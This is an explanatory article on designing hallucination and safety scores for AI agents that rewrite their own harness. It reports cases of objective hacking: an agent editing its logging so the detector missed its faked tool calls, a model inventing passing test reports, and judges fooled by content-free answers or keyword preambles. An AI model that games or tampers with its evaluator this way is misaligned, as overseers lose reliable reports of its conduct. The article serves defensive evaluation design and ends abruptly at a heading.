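# Choosing a hallucination or safety metric for an AI agent that rewrites itself: what makes the score robust or easy to game

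## What the score depends on, and what the agent can change

An AI agent is a language model with a program around it, called the agent harness or scaffold. The harness gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model outputs, stores notes and determines when to stop. To improve an agent, a developer can train the model further or rewrite the harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) surveys work on both approaches and describes harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. An agent can also rewrite its own harness, because a harness is ordinary code and language models can write code.

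In a self-modification loop, an agent edits its own code or prompts, the loop tests and scores the new version, and high-scoring versions become the starting point for later edits. The score that steers this cycle is the fitness signal. The term comes from digital evolution, the breeding of programs by mutation and selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from that field. One recurring kind involves fitness functions that rewarded something other than what the researcher intended.

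A loop can select versions of an agent by the share of programming tasks they solve, or by a measure of safety or hallucination. A model hallucinates when it states as fact something that is false or has no basis. If the loop uses a safety or hallucination measure, the choice of measure determines whether the surviving versions are more truthful or only score better.

### One turn of the loop

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run shell commands and edit files, and builds an archive of its descendants.

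1. **Choose a parent.** The loop draws an agent from the archive by weighted lottery. If α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n the number of its working children, the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n). A childless agent that solves half its tasks has about ten times the chance of a childless agent that solves a fifth.
2. **Find something to change.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
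3. **Edit.** The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Run and score.** The child tries ten tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. If it can still edit code, it gets fifty more. A child that solves over 40% of those sixty and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.
5. **Keep or discard.** Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score. About half of them did.

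Over 80 turns, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The language model stayed frozen, so the gain came from the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and workflow around the model. The agents could edit all of the harness, but not the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

### A score and what it stands for

Call the true quality V and the score M. M is needed because nobody can measure V directly. The evaluator is everything that turns a run into M: records, detectors, judges, tests and the code that combines them.

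In tool-use hallucination, for example, a model claims in plain text that it ran a tool and got a result when no tool ran. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model inside their agents, tended to do this when its input grew very long. In one case it printed a full report of six passing unit tests that it had never run. Sakana AI, one of the laboratories involved, explains in its plain-language account *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log becomes part of the text the model reads, and the agent carries on as though its change had passed. V here is the honesty of the agent's reports about its tools.

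Objective hacking means raising M without solving the problem M stands for. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, call it reward hacking. The easiest form matters most for choosing a metric. A signal is *trivially satisfiable* if an easy edit raises M and leaves V unchanged. An easy edit is, roughly, a few lines that an agent can write in one turn, with far less work than fixing the fault.

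Most formal definitions in the literature use a different criterion. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as what happens when an optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy it is compared with. Both definitions require a fall in V, so an agent that hallucinates exactly as often as its parent but now gets full marks doesn't count as hacking under either. That is too lenient for a safety score, because people will trust the new version more than the old one.

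Skalse and colleagues also proved that if every stochastic policy is available, a proxy can be unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant. Over a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward always exist. These results concern reward functions in a formal model and don't directly apply to Python harnesses, but they suggest that no interesting score survives every possible change. A designer therefore has to limit which changes the agent can make as well as choose a good score.

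Behind all of this stands Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Marilyn Strathern's later wording is the popular one: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both set out a division by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant into four mechanisms:

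- *Regressional:* M is an imperfect stand-in for V, so picking the highest M partly picks for the error.
- *Extremal:* a relation that held among ordinary versions breaks down among extreme ones.
- *Causal:* M and V moved together, but M's movement did not produce V's. A log entry that appears whenever a tool runs is good evidence of tool use, yet printing the entry runs no tool.
- *Adversarial:* some agent deliberately games the proxy.

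Trivial satisfaction is usually the causal kind, and it needs no adversary.

How much harm over-optimising a measure does depends on how the discrepancy between the goal and the measure is distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy, and that long tails favour the strong law. Hallucination scores normally have a ceiling, so this asymptotic result does not apply to them directly. The long-tailed pattern still fits an agent that can edit part of its evaluator, because nearly all its edits barely change the discrepancy but a rare one makes it very large.

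### From event to selection

Five links connect what an agent does to what the loop keeps. In the tool-use case, the *event* is a tool running or failing to run. The *record* is the log entry that code writes about the event. A *detector* searches the record for signs of hallucination. Other code combines the detections from several tasks into a *score*, and *selection* uses the score to decide what to keep. For each link, the designer should ask whether the agent can write to it, can influence it only through its output, or cannot reach it.

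In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents had more control over some parts of the evaluation than others. They could influence selection only through their scores. When the developers tried the loop on tool-use hallucination, the detector was outside the code the agents could see, although it read text they produced. But the agents could edit the harness that wrote the record, and one version reached a perfect score by deleting the lines that logged its tool calls.

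This weakness is more serious for hallucination and safety metrics than for coding metrics. An edit that damages the record generally lowers a coding score, because that score counts successes. But a hallucination score often counts detected faults, so an edit that damages the record or disables the detector leaves fewer faults to count and makes the agent appear to have improved. Any metric that counts detected faults therefore needs separate evidence that the detector was working during the run being scored.

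What the agent can read matters as well as what it can change. In the main programming runs, the o1 model that proposed improvements received the benchmark's private tests, so answers could have leaked into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked logs and edits by hand and found no sign of memorised tests. Their best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its development, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. This is decent evidence of real skill. Whether hiding an evaluator generally protects it is a separate question.

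Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, use a similar breakdown. They sort harness operations into execution, recording, evaluation and selection, and add *propagation*, the supply of code, records and memory to later turns. Through propagation, a false record can distort the next edit as well as the current score, because the agent bases that edit on the failures in the record. The same problem occurred within a single run when the invented test report misled the agent that wrote it.

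They then had a language model search the published runs of several systems for suspect edits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% of the findings concerned recording. In HyperAgents, a later system that lets the search procedure evolve along with the agents, 59% concerned evaluation. These results are consistent with problems concentrating at the links an agent can write to, but two systems with different designs are weak evidence for a general rule.

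### Tampering with the chain and gaming an intact one

An agent can get an undeserved score by altering the evaluator or by exploiting flaws it already has. The standard source for this distinction is *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019; later published in *Synthese*), which uses *tampering* for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself and distinguishes it from *gaming* a reward function.

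Everitt and colleagues' running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area, where the designer wants diamonds. In one version, certain tiles set how many points each object is worth, and the best strategy for a plain reward-maximiser is to step on them until rocks count too, then collect everything. This is *reward-function tampering*, which corresponds to rewriting the detector or the score. In another version, the point values can't be changed, but the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its own camera. This is *input tampering*, which corresponds to falsifying the record. An agent games the system, by contrast, when it finds situations that earn too many points with its reward function and inputs both intact. With a hallucination score, the most obvious way to do this would be to stop making claims.

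The distinction between gaming and tampering is not sharp. Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a kind of gaming, because the reward function works as written but receives false input. They also define tampering relative to conditions that the designer assumes will hold, so nobody can tell from the agent's behaviour alone whether it tampered. This is a problem for a self-modifying agent because its logging code is part of both the evaluator and the harness it is allowed to rewrite. Tidying up the log format is a legitimate edit if the code counts as harness, but tampering if it counts as evaluator. The designer has to specify in advance which lines belong to the evaluator, and preferably move them somewhere the agent cannot write.

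Their method of analysis also applies here. They draw the causal paths from an agent's actions to its reward. If no path runs through a component, the agent has no incentive to alter it for the sake of reward. If a path does, the agent may or may not have such an incentive. Likewise, checking what an agent can reach can rule out abuse of a link, but it cannot show that the agent will abuse one.

Tampering and gaming need different fixes. Moving the log writer out of the harness stops the agent from editing the log, but not from gaming the score by saying little. Everitt and colleagues say that preventing tampering still leaves the problem of specifying a good reward. They also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely as agents grow more capable.

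Variation and selection are enough to produce an agent that games its score, even if the agent doesn't scheme. The evolving programs in the collection by Lehman and colleagues had no foresight, but they still exploited software bugs that their makers did not know about.

### Three kinds of metric

A *marker* is a special token or log entry that code writes when an event occurs, for a detector to look for later. An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads the agent's output and grades it. A *ground-truth check* compares the agent's work with something that doesn't depend on the agent's own account, such as a test result, a reference answer or an execution record. Scores based on these three are open to tampering at different steps.

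| Metric | Record | Detector | Remaining influence through output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log markers | Writable whenever the harness writes the markers | Out of reach if it runs elsewhere | Text that imitates or avoids a marker |
| LLM judge | Writable if the harness assembles the transcript | Open to influence, since the judge reads the agent's own words | Confident wording, omissions |
| Ground-truth check | Out of reach if a separate process keeps it | Out of reach if tests run outside the agent's workspace | Work that fits the tests and little else |

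Where each component runs can matter as much as what kind it is. A test suite isn't a real ground-truth check if it sits in a directory where the agent can write, because the agent can edit the tests. A marker written by a separate process is much more robust than one written by the harness.

### Why selection is harder on a score than measurement

A score that is good enough for a single measurement may still be a poor fitness signal, even when noise is the only problem. Suppose 80 versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 40%, and each is tested on 60 tasks. By chance alone, the best of them will score about 55%, so a loop that reports its best version will show a 15-point gain when no version has improved. The staged testing in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gives the leading versions 140 more tasks, helps reduce this error.

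Adding more tasks does not help against a systematic fault. If one edit in a hundred happens to disable a detector, someone who evaluates a single new version will probably not encounter the problem, but over 80 turns at least one such edit is more likely than not to appear. By the parent-selection formula above, an edit that raises a score from 20% to 50% without improving anything makes its version ten times as likely to have offspring, which inherit the edit. The published rule happens to bar agents with a perfect score from becoming parents, so a version that fakes full marks would have no further offspring, but it would still top the results.

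Keeping weak versions in the archive is useful, because the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two dips in performance, and a variant of the loop that always built on the current best version reached only 39.7% instead of 50%. But the archive also keeps faulty versions available as parents for the rest of the run.

Wang and colleagues give the best evidence so far that suspect edits persist. They traced the ancestry of the final best agents and counted the suspect edits that were still active: 3.5 on average in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in HyperAgents. Some had appeared within the first ten turns and lasted to the end of runs of 80 to 100 turns. The counts come from a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, which in a test with planted edits caught about 75% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless counterparts, so some findings are surely false alarms and others are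 missing. An edit can also be counted without having raised the score, because the definitions ignore whether it benefited the version that carried it, and a bad edit can be inherited alongside a useful one. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence that these edits are inherited than that selection favoured them. In AFlow, the final agents carried only 0.3 findings on average. Its runs lasted at most 20 turns, but it also differs from the other two systems in design, so run length may not be the reason.

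## Detectors that look for special tokens or log markers

In a case study in an appendix to their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect hallucination score by changing its own logging. They include the code change, so readers can trace the failure step by step.

### The hallucination run

Zhang and colleagues did not test why the model faked tool calls when its input, which included all earlier calls and outputs, grew very long. A likely explanation is that a language model continues the text it receives. After dozens of calls and results, the natural continuation is another call and result, and the model can generate both as ordinary text. The invented report of six passing tests for a database command in Django, a Python web framework, includes a running time of 0.001 seconds and a comment that this speed is normal because the tests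 only imitate the database program.

To detect these fakes, the harness wrote special tokens into the log whenever it ran a tool, and a separate function searched the model's plain text for them. Only the harness was supposed to write these tokens, so finding one in the model's own text meant that the model had imitated a tool call. The method only catches fakes in which the model copies the token, so it would miss a model that simply writes "I ran the tests and they pass."

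Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, compared with up to 200 in the main runs. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that three were enough because an agent that hallucinates in one task will probably do so in others. Three tasks are a reasonable test for noticing a constant fault, but they give only weak evidence that a fault has gone. If the tasks were independent, a version that still faked calls in 30% of tasks would show no faked calls in three tasks about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). If hallucinations in different tasks are correlated, as Zhang and colleagues assumed, this would happen even more often.

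The score for a task had two parts. The agent earned up to 1 point if the detector found no hallucination. Only then could it earn up to 1 more, if every call to Claude used a tool. On the simplest reading, where each part is all or nothing, the score is

S = ⅓ Σ hᵢ(1 + uᵢ),

where hᵢ is 1 if the detector found no hallucination in task i, and uᵢ is 1 if every call in that task used a tool. S runs from 0 to 2. The loop ran for 150 turns, almost twice as many as in the main experiment.

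### Nodes 96 and 114

Zhang and colleagues number the archived agents as nodes of a tree and single out two of them. Node 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67, and node 114 had a perfect score of 2.0.

A mean of 1.67 over three tasks is a total of 5. If each part is scored all or nothing, the tasks must have scored 2, 2 and 1. Partial credit would allow other splits, such as 2, 1.5 and 1.5. Either way, no task scored below about 1, because the other two can add at most 4. So apparently the detector found no hallucination in any of node 96's tasks, and the mean fell a third of a point short because of tool use.

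Node 96 achieved its score partly by deleting text. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls, which made hallucinations easier to detect. Later changes tried several remedies, including one that removed faked tool text from the output when the code determined that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues judge that this version addressed hallucination to some extent without objective hacking. That seems reasonable, since an agent can't be misled by an invented test report that it never reads again. But the model may still invent reports as often as before, and deleting them also leaves less for the detector to find. Zhang and colleagues published no separate count of faked calls before and after the changes, so the size of the real improvement is unknown.

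Node 114 needed only two modifications from the starting agent. The second removed the tokens from the log, although the agent had been told not to change them. Zhang and colleagues report that the underlying hallucination remained.

### The published edit

In the file that runs the conversation with Claude, the original code ran the requested tool and then added three marked entries to the log, for the tool's name, its input and its result. The new code still runs the tool but logs the same three items in one structured entry with ordinary field names. A second change does the same for the model's reply after a tool call. According to a comment in the new code, the purpose is to use a structured format instead of text markers.

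The log therefore lost no information about real tool calls. A reviewer unaware of the detector might well have approved the edit as a tidy-up, and a different detector could have counted the calls from the new entries. But this detector searched only for the old tokens. Once the harness stopped writing them, the model had no fresh examples to copy, and a fake in the new format would not match the search. The detector found zero hallucinations, so the agent received full marks for the first part of the score.

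The second part is harder to explain. A score of 2.0 requires tool use in every call on all three tasks, but a check that counted the old tokens should have found no tool use. The check may have read some other record, such as the raw messages exchanged with Claude, or it may have passed by default when it found no tokens. The README in Zhang and colleagues' public repository lists evaluation code for the two programming benchmarks but none for the hallucination score, so the published description doesn't settle which happened. The difference matters to anyone copying the design, because in the first case half of the score withstood the edit, while in the second a single edit defeated both halves.

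The run is good evidence that this failure can happen, but very weak evidence of how often it does. Sakana AI says the system removed the markers in "some cases" and proposed real solutions in many others, but gives no counts, and the appendix documents one case from one run. The model dates from 2024, and a newer one might fake fewer calls or obey the instruction about the tokens, but it might also make edits that are harder to notice.

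### What hiding the detector left exposed

Node 114 appeared even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself. They found that objective hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, but gave no rates, so we can't tell from their account how much hiding the functions helped.

Hiding the function kept its search rule secret, but the function still depended on tokens written by code that the agent could edit. Any edit that changed the tokens would defeat it, even if the agent didn't know how the search worked and wasn't trying to cheat. The instruction to leave the tokens alone may also have revealed that other code relied on them.

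Keeping the detector's rule secret helps more against edits that depend on its details. An agent that knows exactly which text the detector looks for can write a filter that deletes this text from the model's output and leaves the rest of the faked report in place. Without those details, it would have to guess what to delete. But the agent can get the same result much more easily by changing the lines that write the markers, which it has to read to work on its own code.

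### When missing evidence counts as success

A marker detector *fails open*, meaning that a fault lets everything through, as when an electric lock releases in a power cut. The detector reports zero after an honest run, but also if the harness has stopped writing tokens, the log is empty, the search has crashed and returned nothing, or the model fakes its calls in ordinary prose.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give a definition that makes the fault precise. Let τ be a complete run, c(τ) the truth of some claim about it, and φ(τ) the evidence the evaluator retains. The evidence is sufficient for the claim only if, for any two runs,

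φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

Evidence can settle a claim about a run only if the claim is true of every run that leaves the same evidence, or false of every one. Marker counts don't meet this condition for the claim "this agent faked no tool calls." An honest run and a run full of fakes with the tokens removed can both have a count of zero. Searching more carefully for the markers wouldn't distinguish them, because both counts would still be zero.

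Zhu and Chang's verifier returns one of three verdicts: pass, invalid, or inconclusive if evidence is missing. It also checks coverage, or whether the records include every run that should have happened. In a simulated marketplace of buyers and sellers, they signed a list of 30 runs before any of them started. When they withheld the final record of one run, the verifier returned an inconclusive verdict on coverage. Without the list, an auditor would have seen 29 complete records and no sign of a gap. The test was small, and one operator controlled every role in it, so it demonstrates the design more than its security. The evaluator in a self-modification loop can easily use the same method by fixing the list of tasks before running a new version.

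The loop still needs a numeric score, so the designer has to decide how to score a task whose record is incomplete. Suppose a version of the agent scores 2, 2 and 0 on three tasks, for a mean of 1.33. If the evaluator averages only the tasks with complete records, the version can raise its mean to 2.0 by losing the log of the task it failed. Counting a missing record as zero removes that advantage, but it sometimes lowers a version's score because of a fault in the evaluator. A sensible compromise is to rerun the task once and score it zero if the record is missing again.

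Designers who keep a marker detector can at least test that the markers still work. Before scoring a version of the agent, the evaluator runs a known command through that version's harness and checks that the expected token appears in the log. Node 114 would have failed this test. Testing only the detector, on an old transcript containing a marked fake, would have missed the problem because the detector was intact. But the harness test only shows that the markers worked when it ran. An agent that can edit the logging code can still write markers under some conditions and omit them under others.

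### An execution record outside the agent's reach

A more robust fix is for the evaluator to keep its own record of tool calls. The component that executes commands runs outside the harness, in a process the agent cannot modify, and records each command, when it ran, and its output. After the run, the evaluator checks that each of the agent's claims about its tool use matches a recorded call.

Take a run in which the agent claims ten tool calls, of which seven happened and three are fabricated. The two methods compare as follows:

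| Condition | Fakes found by marker detector | Fakes found by matching claims to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Markers intact, and the model copies one into each fake | 3 | 3 |
| Harness no longer writes markers | 0 | 3 |
| Markers intact, but the fakes are in ordinary prose | 0 | 3, if the evaluator finds the claims |
| Evaluator's recorder has failed | 3 | 10, or inconclusive |

When a detector matches claims against the record, an agent that interferes with the record makes its own score worse, because it removes support for its true claims without adding any for its false ones.

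The evaluator has to match individual calls, not just compare totals. Suppose the agent claims ten calls and the record also contains ten, but three of the claims are false and three real calls go unmentioned. Comparing totals shows no discrepancy, whereas matching finds three fabrications. Agents do leave out most of what they do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with tool logs from 5,851 real coding sessions and found that a report refers to only about one action in eleven. Unmentioned calls are therefore normal, and the evaluator should count only the claims that have no recorded call. Each recorded call should support only one claim to have made it, or an agent could use a single test run to back up claims of three invented runs.

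Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat a negative claim, such as "I did not modify the config", as supported when no log entry involves the file in question. About 5% of the claims they extracted were negative. If the log is incomplete, an untrue claim of this kind can pass, even when the evaluator keeps the log. An evaluator could instead compare the files before and after the run, which doesn't depend on having logged every step.

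The level at which actions are recorded also affects which new tools the agent can develop. Some of the useful changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine were new or better tools, and a recorder that recognises only the original tools would treat real calls to new ones as fabrications. Recording at a lower level, where commands run and files change, lets the agent add tools freely, but the evaluator must do more work to match a claim such as "I searched the repository" to several low-level events.

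*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows how much scores can change when answers are checked against an execution record. Gurram re-scored thousands of runs in which 13 models used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, a simple text-matching score marked 63.4% of 306 answers correct, but a validator that checked the executed calls, their parameters and the values in the answer accepted 5.6%. The model had run no tool in 94% of these cases, but its answers passed the text match because they mentioned the right city or event.

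Under a cautious rule, between 0% and 42.5% of runs contained fabricated tool use, depending on the model. The harness caused much of this. When a model requested an action and gave a final answer in the same output, the harness accepted both and ended the run before executing the action. Of 469 proprietary-model runs with no tool call, 462 followed this pattern. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface. These figures suggest that an ordinary harness edit can make an agent fabricate tool use much less often, which is encouraging for self-modification. But the score must not depend on the harness's own log, because a damaging edit may be only a few lines away from the useful one in the same file.

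However, Gurram's rule would be a poor fitness signal as it stands, because it flags a run only if the agent obtained no tool output at all. In the example with seven real calls and three fakes, it would miss all three fakes. An agent could pass by making one trivial call at the start of every task.

### Signed receipts

In 2026 several researchers proposed giving each tool call a signed receipt. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the runtime, the program that executes the tools, produces one receipt per call. The receipt contains the tool's name, fingerprints of the input and output, a count of results, some key facts, the time, and a signature made with a secret key. The runtime gives the model the receipt's identifier but never the key. If the model cites a receipt that does not exist, the evaluator can discover this by looking it up. If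 the model reports that a search found five emails but the receipt records three, the evaluator can detect the mismatch, which would not be possible with a bare list of calls.

Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of them with planted hallucinations. The system detected 94.2% of fabricated tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. The baseline closest to a marker search, which matched text patterns in the output, caught 20% of fabricated calls. The comparison strongly favours receipts, but there are reasons for some caution about the exact numbers. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, although the rates for the six equally common types of hallucination average about 87%. Fabricated calls were also easy to detect, because he created them by inserting references to nonexistent calls. A faked result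 in loose prose may be much harder to connect to a missing receipt.

The security claim also needs adapting, because Basu assumes that the model cannot reach the key. That is reasonable for an ordinary agent, but an agent in a self-modification loop may be able to rewrite the runtime. If the key or the signing code is in the editable harness, a new version can sign receipts for calls that never happened. The printed receipt format has a smaller gap. Its signature covers the identifier, tool name, fingerprints and time, but not the result count or the key facts, although Basu's text lists the count among the protected fields. A loop that scores agents on the count or the key facts should sign them too.

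*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) argues that the agent's side cannot be trusted to log its own activity. It proposes that the service receiving a call sign a receipt of what it observed, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it to a public log. This suits calls to outside services, but most calls by a coding agent are shell commands and file edits, which have no outside recipient. The sandbox that executes them can sign the receipts instead if the evaluator controls it. Figuera analyses the protocol's security and measures the speed of its cryptography, but does not measure how many hallucinations it would catch.

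Signatures protect a record only after somebody has made it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system, guarantees the integrity of the events it records but explicitly does not aim to guarantee that every event reaches it. Zhu and Chang found a related limit when they tested whether different kinds of evidence could settle 12 claims about their marketplace experiments. A generic signed receipt settled none, because it lacked the details the claims were about. Their own format settled all 12, but they had designed it for those claims.

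For a loop on a single machine, keeping the evaluator's record separate from the agent matters more than signing it. If the evaluator keeps the record in a process and a directory that the agent cannot write to, signatures add little. They become useful when receipts pass through storage the agent can access, or when someone outside the project has to check the result later.

### Finding the claims

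The execution record shows what ran, but the evaluator must still work out what the agent claimed in its free-text report. An agent that writes "Tests are green after the refactor" is claiming a test run without naming a command. A person or a program has to recognise that claim and decide which record would support it.

Simple rules make predictable mistakes. Gurram compared his rule for spotting fabrication with a language model's verdicts on 734 runs without a tool call. The model also flagged 96% of the runs that the rule flagged, but the rule missed about a third of the runs that the model flagged. Both figures are provisional because the comparison has no human labels yet. In a separate monitor, he tried flagging any answer that contained a number absent from the tool outputs. Only 24% of the answers it stopped were real errors, worse than picking answers at random, partly because the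 pattern matched list numbering and pieces of dates.

Using a language model as the reader brings the problems of LLM judges into a system meant to avoid them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first matched claims to log entries by file name or command, then used a language model for the claims these rules could not match. When they checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, they found that it had accepted 37 of the 63 claims the human coder judged unsupported and rejected 7 of the 36 supported ones. They drew the sample evenly from different kinds of verdict, so these rates do not describe all claims, but the errors were serious enough that they declined to draw any conclusion from the model's verdicts.

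Errors like these do more harm in a self-modification loop than in a survey, because versions of the agent differ in how they write. A strict rule checks claims that name a file or command, while a lenient reader checks vague ones. If a harness edit makes reports vaguer, more false claims will pass, and the loop will favour that edit even though the agent fabricates as much as before. An agent can also lower its count of fabrications by making fewer claims.

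Requiring structured claims removes part of the difficulty. In Basu's system, the model must label each factual statement with its source and the identifier of the receipt that supports it, and the verifier treats an unlabelled answer as unsupported. Between 85% and 92% of answers followed the format, depending on the model. An evaluator could adopt the same rule and give no credit for an unlabelled claim of tool use, so that vague wording lowers the score. It would still need to search the rest of the text for unlabelled claims, and the agent should not be able to change the reader that does this search or the record.

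## LLM judges and other learned detectors

An evaluator usually relies on an LLM judge to find claims in open-ended text. A developer can also let the judge produce the whole score. The agent can then change the score without touching the evaluator's code, because the judge reads text that the agent wrote.

### How a judge turns text into a score

A judge usually scores hallucination by splitting an answer into factual claims and checking each one against a source, such as a document, a web search or an execution record. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract about 63 claims from each long answer on subjects such as biology and law, then search the web to decide which had support.

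A simple score divides the number of supported claims by the number of claims the judge finds. Suppose an agent makes 20 claims, four of them false, and scores 80%. If it words three of the false claims so vaguely that the judge doesn't extract them, its score rises to 16/17, or 94%, though its readers are no better informed.

To score safety, or quality in general, a judge can grade a transcript against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Criterion k has a weight w_k, positive for desirable properties and negative for undesirable ones, and the judge sets g_k to 1 if it thinks the criterion holds and to 0 otherwise. The score is

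R = [Σ_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + Σ_{w_k<0} |w_k| (1 − g_k)] / Σ |w_k|.

A rubric might have three criteria: the agent asked before deleting files (weight 5), it reported every failed command (3), and it claimed a test run that the transcript doesn't show (−2). An agent that asked first, hid a failure and invented a test run scores 5/10. If it adds the sentence "All errors are reported above" and the judge therefore marks the reporting criterion as met, the score rises to 8/10, although the agent has only added another false statement.

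A designer can put a log writer out of the agent's reach but can't do the same with this text. The designer can still have a separate process assemble the rest of the transcript, so that the agent can't leave out the failed command altogether.

### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an extreme case by accident. They were training a model on questions with known answers, using a judge to compare each response with the reference answer. The training collapsed when the model learned to write only a short stock opening to a solution, which the judge kept marking correct.

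They then tried ten such content-free responses, some of them a single punctuation mark, on a range of judges and five sets of reasoning questions. The table gives the share that the judges accepted, both on average across all combinations and for the worst combination. It also gives the judges' agreement with human graders on 500 ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

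| Judge | Agreement with humans | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | not given | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | not given | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| 7B judge trained to resist | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. Agreement on ordinary work is therefore a poor predictor of how a judge will behave once an agent is optimising against it. A sample of honest answers contains hardly any empty ones, so this weakness is easy to miss.

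The last row is encouraging. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments wrong and added them to the judge's training data. The resulting judge rejected nearly all ten test responses, none of which were in the added data. But these responses closely resemble the fragments it learned to reject, so the result doesn't show the judge would resist a different trick.

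Newer judges are only partly resistant to gaming. The strongest proprietary models in this test did much better than the open ones, but Claude 4 Sonnet still accepted 28% of the empty answers to competition mathematics problems. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The later evidence comes from training experiments in which models found subtler ways to score well.

### What a prompt optimiser found

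*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes something closer to a self-modification loop. Over several months, one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions, and the loop kept or discarded each rewrite according to its score. The ten evaluation suites had between 9 and 100 cases each. Nine covered legal and commercial documents, and one covered code quality.

This is a field report by a single author. All the models came from one proprietary family, each pass rate comes from a single run, and outsiders can't inspect the systems. The report is good evidence that these failures occur in practice, but not of how common they are.

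In the suites on legal compliance, the evaluator graded whether the agent classified a contract clause correctly, quoted the right words, and gave an explanation that matched a human reviewer's. An LLM judge scored the explanations and gave a lot of weight to certain terms. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The score for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

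Wahi gives no figures for the precision, and the two percentages probably cover different numbers of cases. The compliance suites have at most 19 cases, so 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and no whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain. The mechanism is still plausible, because Wahi also saw a judge of this kind fail a correct explanation for lacking a standard phrase, and an optimiser scored by such a judge will be rewarded for inserting the phrase everywhere.

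The code-quality judge was also too lenient. It gave a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the code kept allocating memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. A human expert gave the service 1. A user-interface component with a similar leak got 4 from the judge and 2 from the expert. The judge also gave 4 to a library that contained production passwords and silently discarded errors, and it praised the error handling as defensive. It had identified the relevant code but got its effect wrong, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

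Leniency is more useful to an optimiser than random error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum. In the notation used earlier for score and true quality, this is

M = V + B + ε,

where B is the judge's systematic bias towards certain features of the text and ε is random error. Hacking occurs when optimisation raises the average B. Asking the same judge ten times and averaging the results makes ε about three times smaller, but leaves B as it was. Leniency also seems to be the usual direction of error. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five candidate judges with a panel of stronger ones, and all five gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit.

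### The rubric that disappeared

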